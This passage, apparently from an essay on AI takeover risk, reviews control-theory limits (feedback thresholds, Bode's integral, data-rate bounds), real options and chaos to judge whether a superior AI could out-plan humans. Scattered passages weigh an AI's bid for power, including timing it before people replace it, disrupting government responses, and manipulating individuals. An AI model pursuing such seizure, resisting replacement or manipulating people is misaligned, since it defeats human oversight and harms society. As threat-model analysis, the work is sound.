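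This weakens Barak and Edelman's case, which rests on the decay of forecasts at long range. If planners seldom need those forecasts, it matters less that extra intelligence can't improve them. But it also weakens the assumption that a machine would beat people through foresight. People can replan too, and they lose little by lacking long-range forecasts if those are of little use to anyone. The machine's advantage would then have to come from seeing and reacting sooner.

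The model best suits decisions that can be revised often. *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (AEA, 2021), the American Economic Association's summary of the work, contrasts planners who can keep adjusting with farmers who can't change their crops after the start of the season. The model also leaves out ruin, since the planner can always correct a bad setting next period by paying an adjustment cost. It also assumes that the planner's actions don't affect how the surroundings change. Millner and Heyen say that their lessons therefore apply to individuals and firms but less to large actors who alter their own surroundings. For example, the model fits a town adapting to climate change but not the world deciding how much carbon to emit. An AI trying to take control of a society would also be a large actor of this kind.

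### How steep an unknown function can be

The planners discussed so far lose something while they wait, but their errors don't compound. Correcting errors through feedback is harder when a wrong action makes the next situation both worse and less familiar. Guo's *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism* surveys work on how much ignorance feedback can overcome in such systems.

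Guo defines a feedback law as any rule that turns the observations made so far into the next action. The rule can use any learning method and any amount of computation. A result that holds for every feedback law therefore holds for a planner of any intelligence, provided the planner starts with the same knowledge and has the same means of acting.

The simplest case has a single quantity y, which changes from one step to the next according to

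y(t+1) = f(y(t)) + u(t) + w(t+1)

Here u is the planner's action, w is noise of limited size, and f describes where the system would go if left alone. A planner who knew f could cancel it by choosing u = −f(y), which would leave only the noise. But this planner doesn't know f, which could be any function in a class that Guo describes by a number L limiting how steep the functions can be. Roughly, the values of f at two states far apart differ by at most L times the distance between them, though L doesn't limit small jumps in f.

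Xie and Guo (2000), in *How much Uncertainty can be Dealt with by Feedback?*, found the exact limit. If L is less than 3/2 + √2, about 2.91, a single feedback law keeps y bounded for every function in the class. At or above that value, for any feedback law and any starting point, some function in the class makes y unbounded.

The number comes from a race between error and experience. When the successful law reaches an unfamiliar state, it assumes that f has the same value there as at the nearest state it has already visited, and it aims for the middle of the range visited so far. Its guess about f can be wrong by up to L times the distance to that nearest state. Suppose the states visited so far span a range of width 1, and the system has just landed 1 unit outside it. If we ignore the noise and let every guess be as wrong as possible, this is what happens:

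- If L is 3, the guess is wrong by 3. The range is now 2 wide, so its middle is 1 unit from either end, and the system lands 2 units outside. The next miss takes it 4 units outside, then 8, doubling every time.
- If L is 2, the system lands 1 unit outside, then half a unit outside, and then back within the range.

In both cases, each miss extends the range of familiar states, which gives the planner more room for the next miss. This room eventually grows faster than the misses below 2.91, but the misses can outgrow it above that threshold. Xie and Guo's result shows that no cleverer rule can raise the threshold.

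For a single quantity, the system stays within bounds without control if L is less than 1. Feedback nearly triples the steepness the system can tolerate, even though the planner initially knows nothing else about f.

Feedback achieves much less when many quantities affect one another. *A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems* (Liu, 2026) proved that an exact threshold exists for any number of variables and falls toward 1 as the number grows. The threshold is below 1.141 for 100 variables and below 1.01975 for 1,000, so with 1,000 variables the best possible feedback law adds less than 2% to what the system could tolerate without control. With one variable, the states already visited soon surround the new ones, but with many variables the system can keep moving in directions that the planner has never explored.

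Connections between people or firms could also lower the threshold. Li and Shi (2017), in *Feedback Capacity over Networks*, studied networks whose members all follow the same unknown function and influence one another with known strengths. The threshold is then 2.91 divided by the largest total strength of influence on any one member, so a total of 2 lowers it to about 1.46. This threshold applies even to a central controller that sees the whole network and can act on every member.

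In all these results, the obstacle is the planner's ignorance of f. Replanning can't always make up for that ignorance, so premise 3 depends on premise 2. The pessimists' argument requires a planner that knows a good deal at the start, because one that starts with too little knowledge will fail however well it learns along the way.

### When the estimates converge and control still fails

Guo's survey also covers a planner who knows almost everything. The system is now

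y(t+1) = θ f(y(t)) + u(t) + w(t+1)

The planner knows the function f, which grows like y to the power b, and has to estimate only the number θ. The noise w follows a bell curve. If b is less than 4, the planner can use certainty equivalence, which means treating its least-squares estimate of θ as exact, and the total excess loss grows only as the logarithm of time. If b is 4 or more, y has some chance of growing faster than exponentially under any feedback law.

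Control fails only because the system is noisy and the planner also doesn't know θ. The noise leaves a small error in the planner's estimate of θ, and the system multiplies that error by y to the power b. If there were no noise, one informative observation would reveal θ exactly, and the problem would be trivial for any b. The problem would also be easy if the planner knew θ, because it could then cancel everything except the noise.

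We can see roughly why 4 is the critical value by measuring y in multiples of the typical noise. When y is large, the noise is small by comparison, so an observation leaves an error in θ of only about 1/y^b. The system then multiplies this error by the next value of y raised to the power b, so the state after that is about the ratio of the latest state to the one before it, raised to the power b. Suppose an unlucky run of noise takes y from 10 to 100. If b is 3, the next three states are about 1,000, 1,000 and 1, which brings y back to the size of the noise. If b is 4, they are about 10,000, 100 million and 10 quadrillion.

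Guo notes that the planner's estimate of θ converges to the true value even as the system becomes unstable. The instability arises because the accuracy the planner needs rises faster than the accuracy it has. Extra unknown parameters make the problem worse, and with enough of them, feedback can fail for systems of this kind whenever the fastest-growing term has an exponent above 1.

### When observations come too slowly

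In these two systems the planner acts at every step. Guo also considers a system that moves continuously, which the planner observes only at intervals of h, keeping its action constant in between. The planner knows that the system's own rate of change is at most L times the size of the deviation, plus a constant. So L now measures how quickly the deviation could grow per unit of time.

Whether feedback can keep the system within bounds depends on the product Lh, which measures how much can go wrong between observations. If Lh is below log 4, or about 1.39, some feedback law keeps the system within bounds. If it is above 7.53, then for every feedback law there is a possible system that escapes. Ren and Guo (2005) later lowered the second figure to about 4.757 in *An impossibility theorem on sampled-data feedback of uncertain nonlinear systems*.

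A deviation that grows at the maximum rate is multiplied by e^(Lh) between observations. Control is certain to be possible when this factor is 4, and Ren and Guo's limit corresponds to a factor of about 116. If a system's deviations might grow at a rate of up to 10% a day, observing it every 13 days is frequent enough for control to be possible, but no feedback law can guarantee control if the observations are 48 days apart.

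These limits make part of Branwen's claim exact. A planner that halves the interval between observations can cope with an L twice as large, so speed does substitute for knowledge here. With fast enough observations, the planner can cope with any finite L. This helps the pessimists' case, since a machine could plausibly watch and react far more often than a government can. But Ren, Cheng and Guo (2014) point out in *Further Results on Limitations of Sampled-Data Feedback* that physical and computational constraints usually prevent arbitrarily fast sampling. In human affairs, the planner often doesn't set the rate at all, because it has to wait for events such as votes, however often it checks the polls.

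### From equations to people

Nobody can measure L for a parliament or a crowd and compare it with 2.91. The theorems also use a very weak standard of success, requiring only that deviations stay finite. Many quantities that planners care about meet it automatically. Public support, for example, always stays between 0% and 100%. In Xie and Guo's measure, any function that stays within fixed limits has an L of zero, however sharply it jumps inside them. Support therefore counts as controllable under the theorem, but a planner can't use that result to tell whether it will end up at 20% or 80%.

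Most of these results also concern the worst case. To prove that no law works, Xie and Guo needed only one function that defeats each law, and that function may be bizarre. Liu makes this explicit by recasting the problem as a game in which an adversary sees each action before choosing the system's response, constrained only by the limit on steepness. People's responses are rarely so extreme, and a planner who has studied history can rule out most of the functions that would defeat it. The result about the exponent 4 doesn't require an adversary, since ordinary random noise can cause the runaway, though it isn't certain to.

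In other ways the theorems make the planner's task too easy. They assume it observes y exactly, acts on y directly, and can push as hard as it likes without penalty. Real planners also face delays, limited means of influence and steps they can't undo, and a perfect model wouldn't remove those.

The thresholds don't carry over to human affairs, but the underlying race between growing errors and their correction probably does. Replanning should work well where mistakes grow slowly and the planner learns something from each correction that helps with the next. A company adjusting its prices usually faces these conditions. Replanning is much less reliable in a bank run or a mobilization for war, where each wrong step can quickly lead to a situation nobody has seen before. An attempt to overpower humanity could easily become this kind of crisis, although a planner that knew the danger might try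 to proceed slowly enough to avoid it.

A more basic mismatch is that f stays the same in the equations above while the planner learns about it, but people can notice how a planner corrects its mistakes and start to respond differently. Guo (2019) remarked in *Feedback and Uncertainty*, a lecture to control engineers, that many social and economic systems may have objectives of their own and may not fit the traditional framework of control theory or game theory.

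## Limits on replanning that a perfect model does not lift

Xie and Guo's planners fail because they don't know how the system behaves. A planner with a perfect model does know, but replanning often still can't bring it close to the hindsight benchmark, so premise 1 is incomplete. Engineers and economists have worked out how large the remaining gap must be.

### The waterbed effect

Feedback responds to things that have already happened. A late correction still helps if the disturbance lasts, but it makes matters worse if the disturbance has reversed by the time the correction takes effect, as can happen when someone adjusts a shower fed by a slow boiler.

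Engineers treat a disturbance as a mixture of slow and fast fluctuations. For each frequency ω, the sensitivity |S(ω)| is the size of the deviation with feedback divided by its size without. A sensitivity of 0.1 means that feedback removes nine tenths of the deviation, while a sensitivity of 2 means that feedback doubles it. In 1945 the engineer Hendrik Bode showed that reductions at some frequencies have to be paid for at others. Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, give the result as

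∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0, taken over all frequencies from zero to infinity.

The logarithm is negative where feedback reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, so the two areas cancel. The result holds under these conditions:

- The system and its controller are linear, so doubling the disturbance doubles the response, and they don't change over time.
- Neither is unstable by itself, and they are stable when connected.
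- Their combined response fades fast enough at high frequencies. (Technically, it has at least two more poles than zeros.)

Suppose a controller cuts disturbances tenfold over one unit of frequency. The natural logarithm of 0.1 is about −2.3, so the other frequencies must contribute +2.3. If the controller spreads this evenly over two units, it amplifies disturbances there about 3.2 times. Over ten units, it amplifies them by about 26%. A hundredfold cut over the same unit would mean tenfold amplification over two units. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down on a waterbed in one place raises the surface somewhere else.

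In a lecture called *Respect the Unstable*, Gunter Stein, an engineer who worked on aircraft controls, pointed out that real hardware responds predictably only up to some frequency, the "available bandwidth", and that nearly all the amplification has to fit below it (Stein, 2003). A controller therefore can't make the amplification unnoticeable by spreading it thinly over an infinite range of frequencies, though this is possible in theory.

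A planner that knows which disturbances to expect can put the amplification at frequencies where few of them occur. The resulting plan does very well against the slow disturbances it was built for, but worse than no controller if fast ones arrive. Even a planner that knows the exact odds can only choose the best compromise between the two.

The tradeoff depends on these conditions. Emami-Naeini and de Roover analyze an idealized system whose response fades more slowly than the third condition requires, and there the reductions outweigh the amplification. *The Waterbed Effect on Quasiperiodic Disturbance Observer* (2025) examines the use of time delays to avoid the tradeoff for disturbances that nearly repeat themselves. These are a reasonable place to look for an exception, because a repeating disturbance can be predicted from its past, so the correction need not be late.

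### Unstable systems and slow reactions

If a system's deviations grow like e^(pt) without control, the integral equals πp instead of zero, so amplification must exceed reduction by πp.

Stein's main example is the X-29, an experimental American aircraft with forward-swept wings. In some flight conditions its nose would pitch away from level at a rate of p = 6 per second, which doubles a deviation about every eighth of a second. Stein put the available bandwidth at 40 radians per second and assumed that the pilot needed good control up to 3. The smallest possible peak in sensitivity is then

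exp((πp + 3)/40) ≈ 1.7

For a stable aircraft with the same hardware it would be about 1.08. Several design teams searched for a controller that met the usual military safety margins, and they argued for years about each other's mistakes. None succeeded, and the X-29 flew under a special exemption. Stein argued that the teams could have learned from a quick calculation that the specification was barely achievable, if at all.

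In a NASA recheck of this analysis, *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, Grauer (2025) confirmed the general insight but found that Stein was wrong to treat the available bandwidth as a property of the hardware alone, because clever control-law design had raised it from about 25 to about 40 radians per second. Grauer also judged the simple formula too imprecise for design work. However, the integral was 9.5872, or π times the model's growth rate, for each of three successive versions of one X-29 controller. Better design gave the engineers more bandwidth over which to spread the same total amplification.

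Delay tightens the limit further. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, analyse a person balancing a stick on one hand. If the person takes τ seconds to see and react, the worst-case amplification of errors in what they see is at least

e^(pτ)

This is also the factor by which a deviation grows before a correction can take effect. If we ignore the stick's mass and assume a typical human reaction time of about 0.3 seconds, the formula gives a minimum of about 2.6 for a stick 1.5 metres long. Shorter sticks fall faster, so the minimum for one a quarter as long is about 6.5. Leong and Doyle stress that the limit holds whatever the brain decides to do, so even a person who knew the physics of the stick perfectly would face it.

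### A floor for every method

Bode's integral applies to linear controllers, and a very intelligent planner wouldn't restrict itself to those. Fang and Zhu (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Performance Limitations of Feedback Control*, derived a limit that covers any controller, including any machine-learning system, and any kind of plant. They assume only that the controller can't act on information from the future and that the disturbances don't depend on its actions. If h is the entropy of the next disturbance given all the earlier ones, measured in bits, the typical (root-mean-square) error is at least

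2^h / √(2πe)

For disturbances that follow a bell curve, this limit is the standard deviation of the part that the past doesn't predict. If disturbances have a standard deviation of 10 and their history accounts for three quarters of the variance, the remainder has a standard deviation of 5, so no controller can keep its typical error below 5.

A planner that missed the pattern in the history would do worse, and intelligence would help it reach 5. To get below 5, it would need another source of information, such as a sensor that detects disturbances before they arrive.

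### How much the planner has to be told

A planner with a perfect model still has to find out what state the system is in. If a quantity multiplies by *a* at each step, with some noise added, and the planner subtracts a correction, any uncertainty about the quantity also multiplies by *a*. A message that distinguishes M possibilities can shrink that uncertainty by a factor of M at most, so the planner keeps up only if M is greater than *a*, which means it must receive more than log₂(*a*) bits per step. Control theorists call this the data-rate theorem.

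For *a* = 8, the threshold is 3 bits. Three bits distinguish eight possibilities, which is just enough to offset the growth but not the noise. If the noise ranges over an interval of width 1, the width of the planner's uncertainty grows by 1/8 at every step, without limit. With nine possible messages, it settles at 1.

Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, proved that the number of messages needed is always *a* rounded down, plus one, even if the noise is occasionally enormous. The best earlier scheme for unbounded noise with a fixed set of messages needed one more. Kostina and colleagues eliminated the extra message with a cleverer code, and they proved that no code can use fewer messages than theirs.

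A similar limit applies to actions. *Control Capacity* (Ranade and Sahai, 2017) considers a controller that knows the odds of different effects but not how strongly each action will work, so large corrections bring large errors. Suppose an action has the intended effect on average, with a standard deviation of 50%. The paper's formula then implies that no controller can keep the average squared deviation bounded if the system multiplies deviations by more than about 2.2 per step. If the standard deviation is 10%, the limit is about 10. Both limits hold even if the controller observes the system perfectly. A planner that acts through people who carry out instructions unevenly would have this sort of problem.

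These results are closely related. *Convergence of Fundamental Limitations in Feedback Communication, Estimation, and Feedback Control* (Liu and Elia, 2009) shows that for linear systems with Gaussian noise, Bode's integral and the achievable rate of communication are equal and depend on how unstable the system is. Liu and Elia interpret the tradeoffs as the difference between acting on the past alone and also knowing the future, the same difference that separates the informed benchmark from the hindsight benchmark.

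### Commitments that can't be undone

The earlier calculation of the loss from switching plans assumed that switching was possible at a moderate cost, which isn't true of many important decisions. For example, a firm that has built a factory can't get its money back by changing its mind.

Suppose a project costs 100 and in a year will turn out to be worth either 150 or 70, with equal odds. Committing now gains 10 on average. A planner that waits can skip the project if it turns out to be worth 70, which raises the average gain to 25 before any allowance for the lost year. The planner should wait, even though it knows the odds exactly and the project looks profitable today.

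Economists call the right to wait a real option. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, derived a formula for its value and found that, under reasonable assumptions, it may be best to wait until a project is worth twice its cost. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) attributes this effect to two features of the investment decision: the investor can't recover the money and can put off the decision.

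In the simplest version, the cost is fixed and the project's value drifts randomly with a known volatility σ. The payout rate is the yearly income, as a share of the project's value, that the planner gives up by waiting. If it equals the interest rate r, the planner should commit once the project is worth β/(β − 1) times its cost, where

β = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²)

With both rates at 4%, the formula gives:

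| Volatility per year | Value at which to commit, as a multiple of cost | Value of the right to wait, if the project costs 100 and is now worth 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 | 56 |
| 40% | 3.7 | 79 |

Committing at once would gain 50 in either case, so a planner that commits too early loses about 6 at 20% volatility and 29 at 40%. Even with a perfect model, a planner waits because the future value depends on chance and the decision can't be reversed.

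The multiples depend heavily on the assumptions. *Getting real with real options* shows that if investors dislike risk and can't fully insure against it in financial markets, waiting is worth less to them, and in the extreme case they should commit as soon as the project is worth its cost. Competition also lowers the multiples. If waiting loses 12% of the project's value a year to competitors, a more general version of the formula lowers the multiple at 20% volatility from 2 to about 1.2.

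An AI considering an open bid for power would be under pressure both to wait and to act soon. The attempt would be hard to call off, so the AI would have reason to wait for a large margin of safety, but people might improve their defences or replace it in the meantime. The theory doesn't determine which pressure would be stronger, but it implies that the AI would lose something either way, by passing up good opportunities or by committing before it knew how things would turn out.

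### What redesign can change, and what it costs

If the growth rate, the delay, the flow of information and the volatility are fixed, a planner cannot overcome these limits by thinking more. But a planner may be able to change those quantities, and an intelligent one should be good at finding ways to do so.

Cutting the reaction time of a person balancing the short stick from 0.3 to 0.2 seconds lowers the minimum amplification from about 6.5 to 3.5, and a machine that reacted in a hundredth of a second would lower it to about 1.06. Where the person looks also matters. According to Leong and Doyle's formula, someone who can see only a point a third of the way up the long stick faces a limit nearly six times higher than someone watching a point near the top. Choosing what to measure can therefore matter more than reacting faster.

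A planner can also choose systems that are easier to control, but this usually means giving something up. The X-29's designers made it unstable on purpose. Stein explains that a conventional stable aircraft needs a tail that pushes down against the lift of the wings, and it also has to carry the tail's weight. Stability therefore makes the aircraft less efficient on every flight. Even designers who knew everything about the aircraft would still have to choose how much of this robustness penalty to accept.

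Reserve capacity is another form of slack. Suppose that deviations grow by half at each step and that the largest correction available is 10. A deviation of 20 would grow to 30, and the correction would only bring it back to 20. If the deviation is any larger, the planner can't recover, however well it understands the system. It has to keep the system well inside that limit or pay for stronger controls that it will seldom use. Stein describes a prototype of the Swedish Gripen fighter that crashed on landing in 1989. According to media reports, the crash happened because the control laws became unstable when the aircraft's control surfaces couldn't move fast enough.

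Irreversible decisions also become easier if the planner can arrange a way out. *Invest or Exit?* (2019) finds that higher volatility, which usually favors waiting, can make it worth investing sooner if the firm can still abandon the project afterward. Leases, pilot schemes and temporary alliances offer exits, but they tend to cost more or achieve less than a full commitment.

Intelligence could reduce this part of the penalty a great deal, but mostly through engineering and preparation. This work takes time and resources, and the planner has to do it before the crisis starts. The planner also can't control some delays, such as the wait for a vote.

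### From aircraft to societies

The numbers in Bode's integral don't transfer to politics, because a society isn't linear and responds differently to the same policy when people remember the last attempt. A government that fights every slow drift in the economy could plausibly worsen some faster swings, but the theorem doesn't prove that it will.

Taken literally, the data-rate theorem gives optimists even less support. Controlling a quantity that doubles every day requires only slightly more than one bit of information a day, and an AI watching a modern society would receive billions. But it might still lack the right information. A general's decision about which side to take won't appear in any data stream, however large, if the general hasn't told anyone.

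Fang and Zhu's result carries over best because it doesn't require linearity. If part of people's behavior is unpredictable from everything the planner can observe, the planner can't correct for that part in advance. But people also react to what a planner does, which neither this theorem nor the real-options formula accounts for.

Optimists have a further reason to be cautious, because these control limits apply to a planner that is trying to hold something steady. A short stick is hard to balance but easy to knock over. An AI that was only trying to disrupt a government's response wouldn't need to steer the result precisely, while the government would be trying to keep order with delays of days or weeks, so the limits would constrain the government more than the AI. They protect people mainly against plans that require an AI to keep a complicated society running in a particular way for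 a long time.

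## Chaotic systems and the difference between predicting and controlling

A system in which deviations grow quickly is hard to predict and hard to hold steady. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so two copies that start almost alike soon behave differently, even if no chance is involved. Some optimists argue that people and societies are chaotic, and that this limits what any intelligence could do to them.

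### The prediction horizon

Suppose a planner measures the starting state of a chaotic system with a small error ε. After time t the error is about ε·e^(λt), where λ is the growth rate, which mathematicians call the Lyapunov exponent. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches some tolerance Δ, which happens at time

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε)

Each tenfold improvement in measurement accuracy adds the same amount, about 2.3/λ, to this horizon. Heninger and Johnson suggest that this is why weather forecasts have improved at a steady pace while the computing power behind them has grown exponentially.

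The conference paper *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) gives the example of squaring a number, subtracting 1.9, and repeating this once a second. Starting from 0.5, the number goes to −1.65, then to about 0.82, and never settles down. If the starting value is wrong by one part in ten billion, forecasts stay roughly right for 49 seconds. Measuring it a million times more accurately extends this to 74 seconds. The paper concludes that machines with far more computing power may be only slightly better than people at predicting and planning.

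This conclusion assumes that people are already working near the limit. The example starts from an error of one ångström, about the width of an atom, but people measure almost nothing that matters to their plans that precisely.

### Twelve bounces

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) analyses a simplified pinball table with three round disks of radius R = 2 cm, separated by gaps of L = 5 cm. The ball moves without friction, and the player wants to keep it bouncing among the disks for as long as possible. Suppose the ball's path is off by a small distance d when it reaches a disk.

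- Because the disk is round, the surface at the point of impact faces a direction that differs from the expected one by at least d/R.
- The bounce doubles this difference, so the ball leaves at an angle at least 2d/R away from the expected one.
- By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disk, it is off by at least 2dL/R.

With these dimensions, every bounce multiplies the error by at least 5. An error the size of an atom grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, which is more than a disk's radius, so the ball may miss the next disk. Measuring ten times more precisely extends the prediction by only about 1.4 bounces, because 5 to the power 1.4 is roughly 10.

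Heninger treats atomic precision as a limit set by quantum mechanics. This is too strict for a real pinball, which weighs about 80 grams. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle would allow a starting error of around 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times smaller than an atom. But that would only raise the number of predictable bounces from 12 to about 22.

A player who can judge the ball's position to within a millimetre can predict about two bounces. Improving that precision ten-million-fold, to the scale of an atom, adds about ten more, so the player could predict about six times as many. Logarithmic returns can therefore leave plenty of room for improvement above human ability, depending on where people start.

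### From chaotic neurons to unpredictable people

Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos limits achievable skill wherever success depends on predicting chaotic motion. AI Impacts illustrates this with three games. Most people can already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and machines overtook the best human chess players in 1997. In pinball, neither people nor machines can plan more than a few bounces ahead.

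Heninger and Johnson are more tentative about extending the argument to people. Neurons can behave chaotically, and this may amplify atomic-scale noise until it affects what a person does. If so, some human behaviour is unpredictable in principle, and people would be harder for a machine to manipulate. AI Impacts adds that a machine couldn't find the message that works best on someone by testing many on a simulation of their brain.

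The evidence for this is much weaker than it is for pinball. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews experiments on nervous systems of many sizes. Single neurons and small networks can certainly be chaotic. In one group of connected guinea pig neurons, uncertainty about their state doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. Whole-brain recordings are harder to interpret, and researchers disagree about whether the irregularity in normal ones is chaos or noise. The clearest case is an epileptic seizure, during which uncertainty doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. At that rate, measuring the brain a million times more precisely would extend a forecast by about eight seconds. But a seizure is a breakdown of normal brain activity, so it is weak evidence about how people make decisions.

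Other parts of the nervous system are very regular. Nautilus' *Your Brain Is On the Brink of Chaos* (2014) describes the 40,000 neurons that control a heart, which keep it working for years after surgeons move it to another body. Some circuits switch between chaotic and regular behaviour. In rabbits, the neurons that process smells normally fire chaotically but settle into a regular pattern when the rabbit meets a smell it has learned. An ordinary signal from outside can therefore bring order to a chaotic circuit. The Transmitter's *Is the brain uncontrollable like the weather* explains the "critical brain" hypothesis, which holds that brains work best on the boundary between order and disorder.

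Atomic noise can affect behaviour only if each level of the brain passes it on to the next. In a computer chip, electrons jitter at random, but the circuits force every bit to be 0 or 1, so the jitter goes no further. AI Impacts argues that no level of the brain is always stable in this way, and concludes that nobody could completely predict or control a brain.

That is probably right, but manipulating people requires much less than simulating their brains. Fraud already works on many people, and a fraudster who sends a fake invoice only needs to know whether the clerk is likely to pay it. AI Impacts accepts that some human behaviour is predictable long in advance. It also proposes looking at the most effective brainwashing to date to check how manipulable people are, but it had not done this.

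### When averages stay predictable

In the squaring example, nobody can predict the number after 200 steps, but it will certainly lie between −2 and 2, and anyone who has watched it long enough can say how often it falls in each part of that range. Likewise, nobody can predict whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next January, but January will almost certainly be colder there than July. A planner whose success depends only on the average can plan for the average and ignore individual outcomes.

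Large numbers of people also make averages more reliable. If each of a million people independently has a 50% chance of responding in way A, a planner can be nearly certain that the share who do so will be between 49.85% and 50.15%. If the outcome depends on one general with a 50% chance of responding in way A, the size of the population doesn't help.

Heninger and Johnson describe two situations in which even the averages become unpredictable. The system may be non-stationary, meaning its statistics change unpredictably over time, or multistable, meaning it can settle into very different patterns depending on how it starts. A crowd that could either go home or start a riot might be multistable.

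Evidence of chaos in whole societies is limited. AI Impacts cites studies that found chaos in traffic flows, though engineers try to design roads that prevent it. It is more sceptical of such claims about financial markets, where chaos is hard to distinguish from noise. It leaves open the historians' question of whether one person can have a lasting impact on history.

Unpredictability therefore protects people most when a plan depends on a few individuals or on a society close to a tipping point, and an attempt to seize power could easily involve both.

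### How good players get around the chaos

Expert pinball players catch the ball with a flipper, then aim it at a ramp that scores points and sends it back to the flippers. Each catch removes most of the accumulated error before it can grow large, so the players don't need to predict 12 bounces. Heninger also describes this strategy.

Gwern Branwen replies that this concedes the main point, because strict limits on prediction haven't kept scores low. Branwen adds that a player who needed a high score could also cheat, for example by moving the ball with a magnet or opening the machine.

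Another reply is that the argument from chaos would equally rule out the ambitious plans that people already carry out. To show that chaos protects people from a more intelligent machine, an optimist also has to show that people are already close to the limit of what is possible in the skills that matter.

Heninger and Johnson can largely accept this, because they say that many tasks leave ample room to improve on human ability and that chaos doesn't make intelligence useless. The reply is a bigger problem for *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, which infers from the short prediction horizon that machines would be only modestly better planners. That paper also concedes that even a small edge can be decisive. For example, a machine that can predict the stock market five seconds further ahead than its rivals can dominate trading.

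### Steering with small pushes

The sensitivity that ruins forecasts also means that small pushes can have large effects. In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how to use this to control a chaotic system. Such a system keeps passing close to repeating patterns that, once exactly on them, it would follow forever if nothing disturbed it. A controller waits until the system comes near the desired pattern, then makes small, well-timed adjustments to keep it there. It can calculate these adjustments from the system's past behaviour, without knowing the system's equations.

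The squaring example shows how little force control can take. If the number is about −0.966, squaring it and subtracting 1.9 gives −0.966 again. The balance is unstable because each step nearly doubles any small deviation. A planner who can change the 1.9 by up to 0.01 at each step can cancel a deviation of up to about 0.005. The number wanders over a range about 3.6 wide, so the planner might have to wait around 350 steps for it to come that close to −0.966. After that, if random disturbances of up to a millionth hit the number at every step, adjustments of up to about two millionths will keep it near −0.966.

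The planner only has to predict one step ahead. By the data-rate theorem, it needs slightly less than one bit of information per step. A short prediction horizon therefore doesn't by itself show that a system is hard to control.

The planner can never stop steering, because a deviation of a millionth would otherwise grow to about a half within 20 steps. Small pushes can also hold the system only in patterns it already contains.

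AI Impacts adds that the pushes must be the same kind as the disturbances and must arrive before the disturbances grow too large. If a person's behaviour depended on noise in individual molecules, a planner would have to intervene at that scale inside the person's brain. If the noise averages out before it affects behaviour, the disturbances that matter come from the person's surroundings, which a planner might be able to influence. But the person's friends, employer and newspapers would also be influencing them, and a small push might not counter all of these.

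### What avoiding chaos costs

Optimists can answer the example of the expert pinball player by pointing out that a player who sticks to the ramps gives up every shot that would send the ball among the bumpers, including some that would have scored more. Keeping to predictable regions restricts the available plans, so it is a form of hedging and can carry a robustness penalty.

Suppose a route through a chaotic region would yield 100 for a planner who could foresee every bounce, but yields an average of only 40 for one who can't. A safe route always yields 80. If nobody can foresee the bounces, even the most intelligent planner should take the safe route. Its yield matches the informed benchmark, which is the best average possible without foreseeing the bounces, but is 20 below the hindsight benchmark, which assumes every bounce is known.

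How much this matters depends on how good the safe routes are. In pinball they are so good that the penalty is negligible. An AI trying to take power might have a harder choice. War or a coup could bring control quickly, but small accidents may decide the result. Building up money, customers and legal rights is more predictable but slower, which gives people more time to notice and respond.

The AI also might not be able to stay on the safe route. Heninger mentions that some pinball ramps release extra balls after a few uses, and guesses that designers do this to bring chaos back into the game. People who noticed a bid for power could similarly provoke a crisis, although this would disrupt their own plans too.

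### What weather forecasts show

Weather is the best place to measure how far extra skill can extend a prediction horizon, because forecasters can check their predictions every day. The limit on weather forecasts is also stricter than the formula for T implies. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, explain that tiny errors grow fastest in storm clouds, where they can completely change the cloud pattern within 6 to 12 hours. The errors then spread to larger and larger weather systems and affect the whole planet after about two weeks.

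Because smaller errors grow faster, each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before. Suppose that errors the size of a large weather system take five days to spoil the global forecast. Errors half that size take three days to grow to the size of a large weather system, and each further halving adds only 60% as much time as the previous one. The total, 5 + 3 + 1.8 + …, never exceeds 12.5 days, no matter how fine the measurements are.

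Forecasters have not reached this limit. Selz and Craig cite an estimate that the limit will become the main obstacle only when errors in the starting conditions are about a tenth of their current size. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) summarizes earlier research suggesting that such an improvement would make forecasts outside the tropics useful for about 15 days. Averaging many forecasts might extend this to about 23 days.

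Machine learning has modestly improved weather forecasting. In December 2025 the American weather agency NOAA put a set of AI-driven global models into operation. In early results, one of them gave useful forecasts 18 to 24 hours further ahead than the agency's traditional system, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025).

The gains are smaller near the two-week limit. In *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability*, Decancq, Mortier and colleagues (2026) compared six AI models' forecasts of land temperature 10 to 15 days ahead with the historical average for the time of year. Only two models had smaller errors than the historical average, by 8.0% and 5.3%. By day 15, the better model's errors were only 3% smaller, and the other's were slightly larger. Both tended to produce overly smooth forecasts, which reduces the typical error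 but misses extremes. All six easily beat the historical average in regions hit by extreme heat, but a historical average is bound to do badly on days chosen for being unusual.

### Why leaving things out can help

In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that AI weather models do well partly because their training data leave out small, fast processes. The models learn the average effect of these processes on large weather systems, but not the rapid error growth the processes cause.

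Part of the evidence comes from Pangu-Weather, an AI weather model developed by Huawei. A version that forecasts in 24-hour steps is useful for 9.3 days, while one that forecasts in one-hour steps is useful for only 2.0 days. This comparison doesn't settle the matter, because the hourly version can also compound its errors 24 times a day instead of once. Hassanzadeh and colleagues therefore ran a cleaner test on a simplified system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them with about a seventh of the error of networks given all the data.

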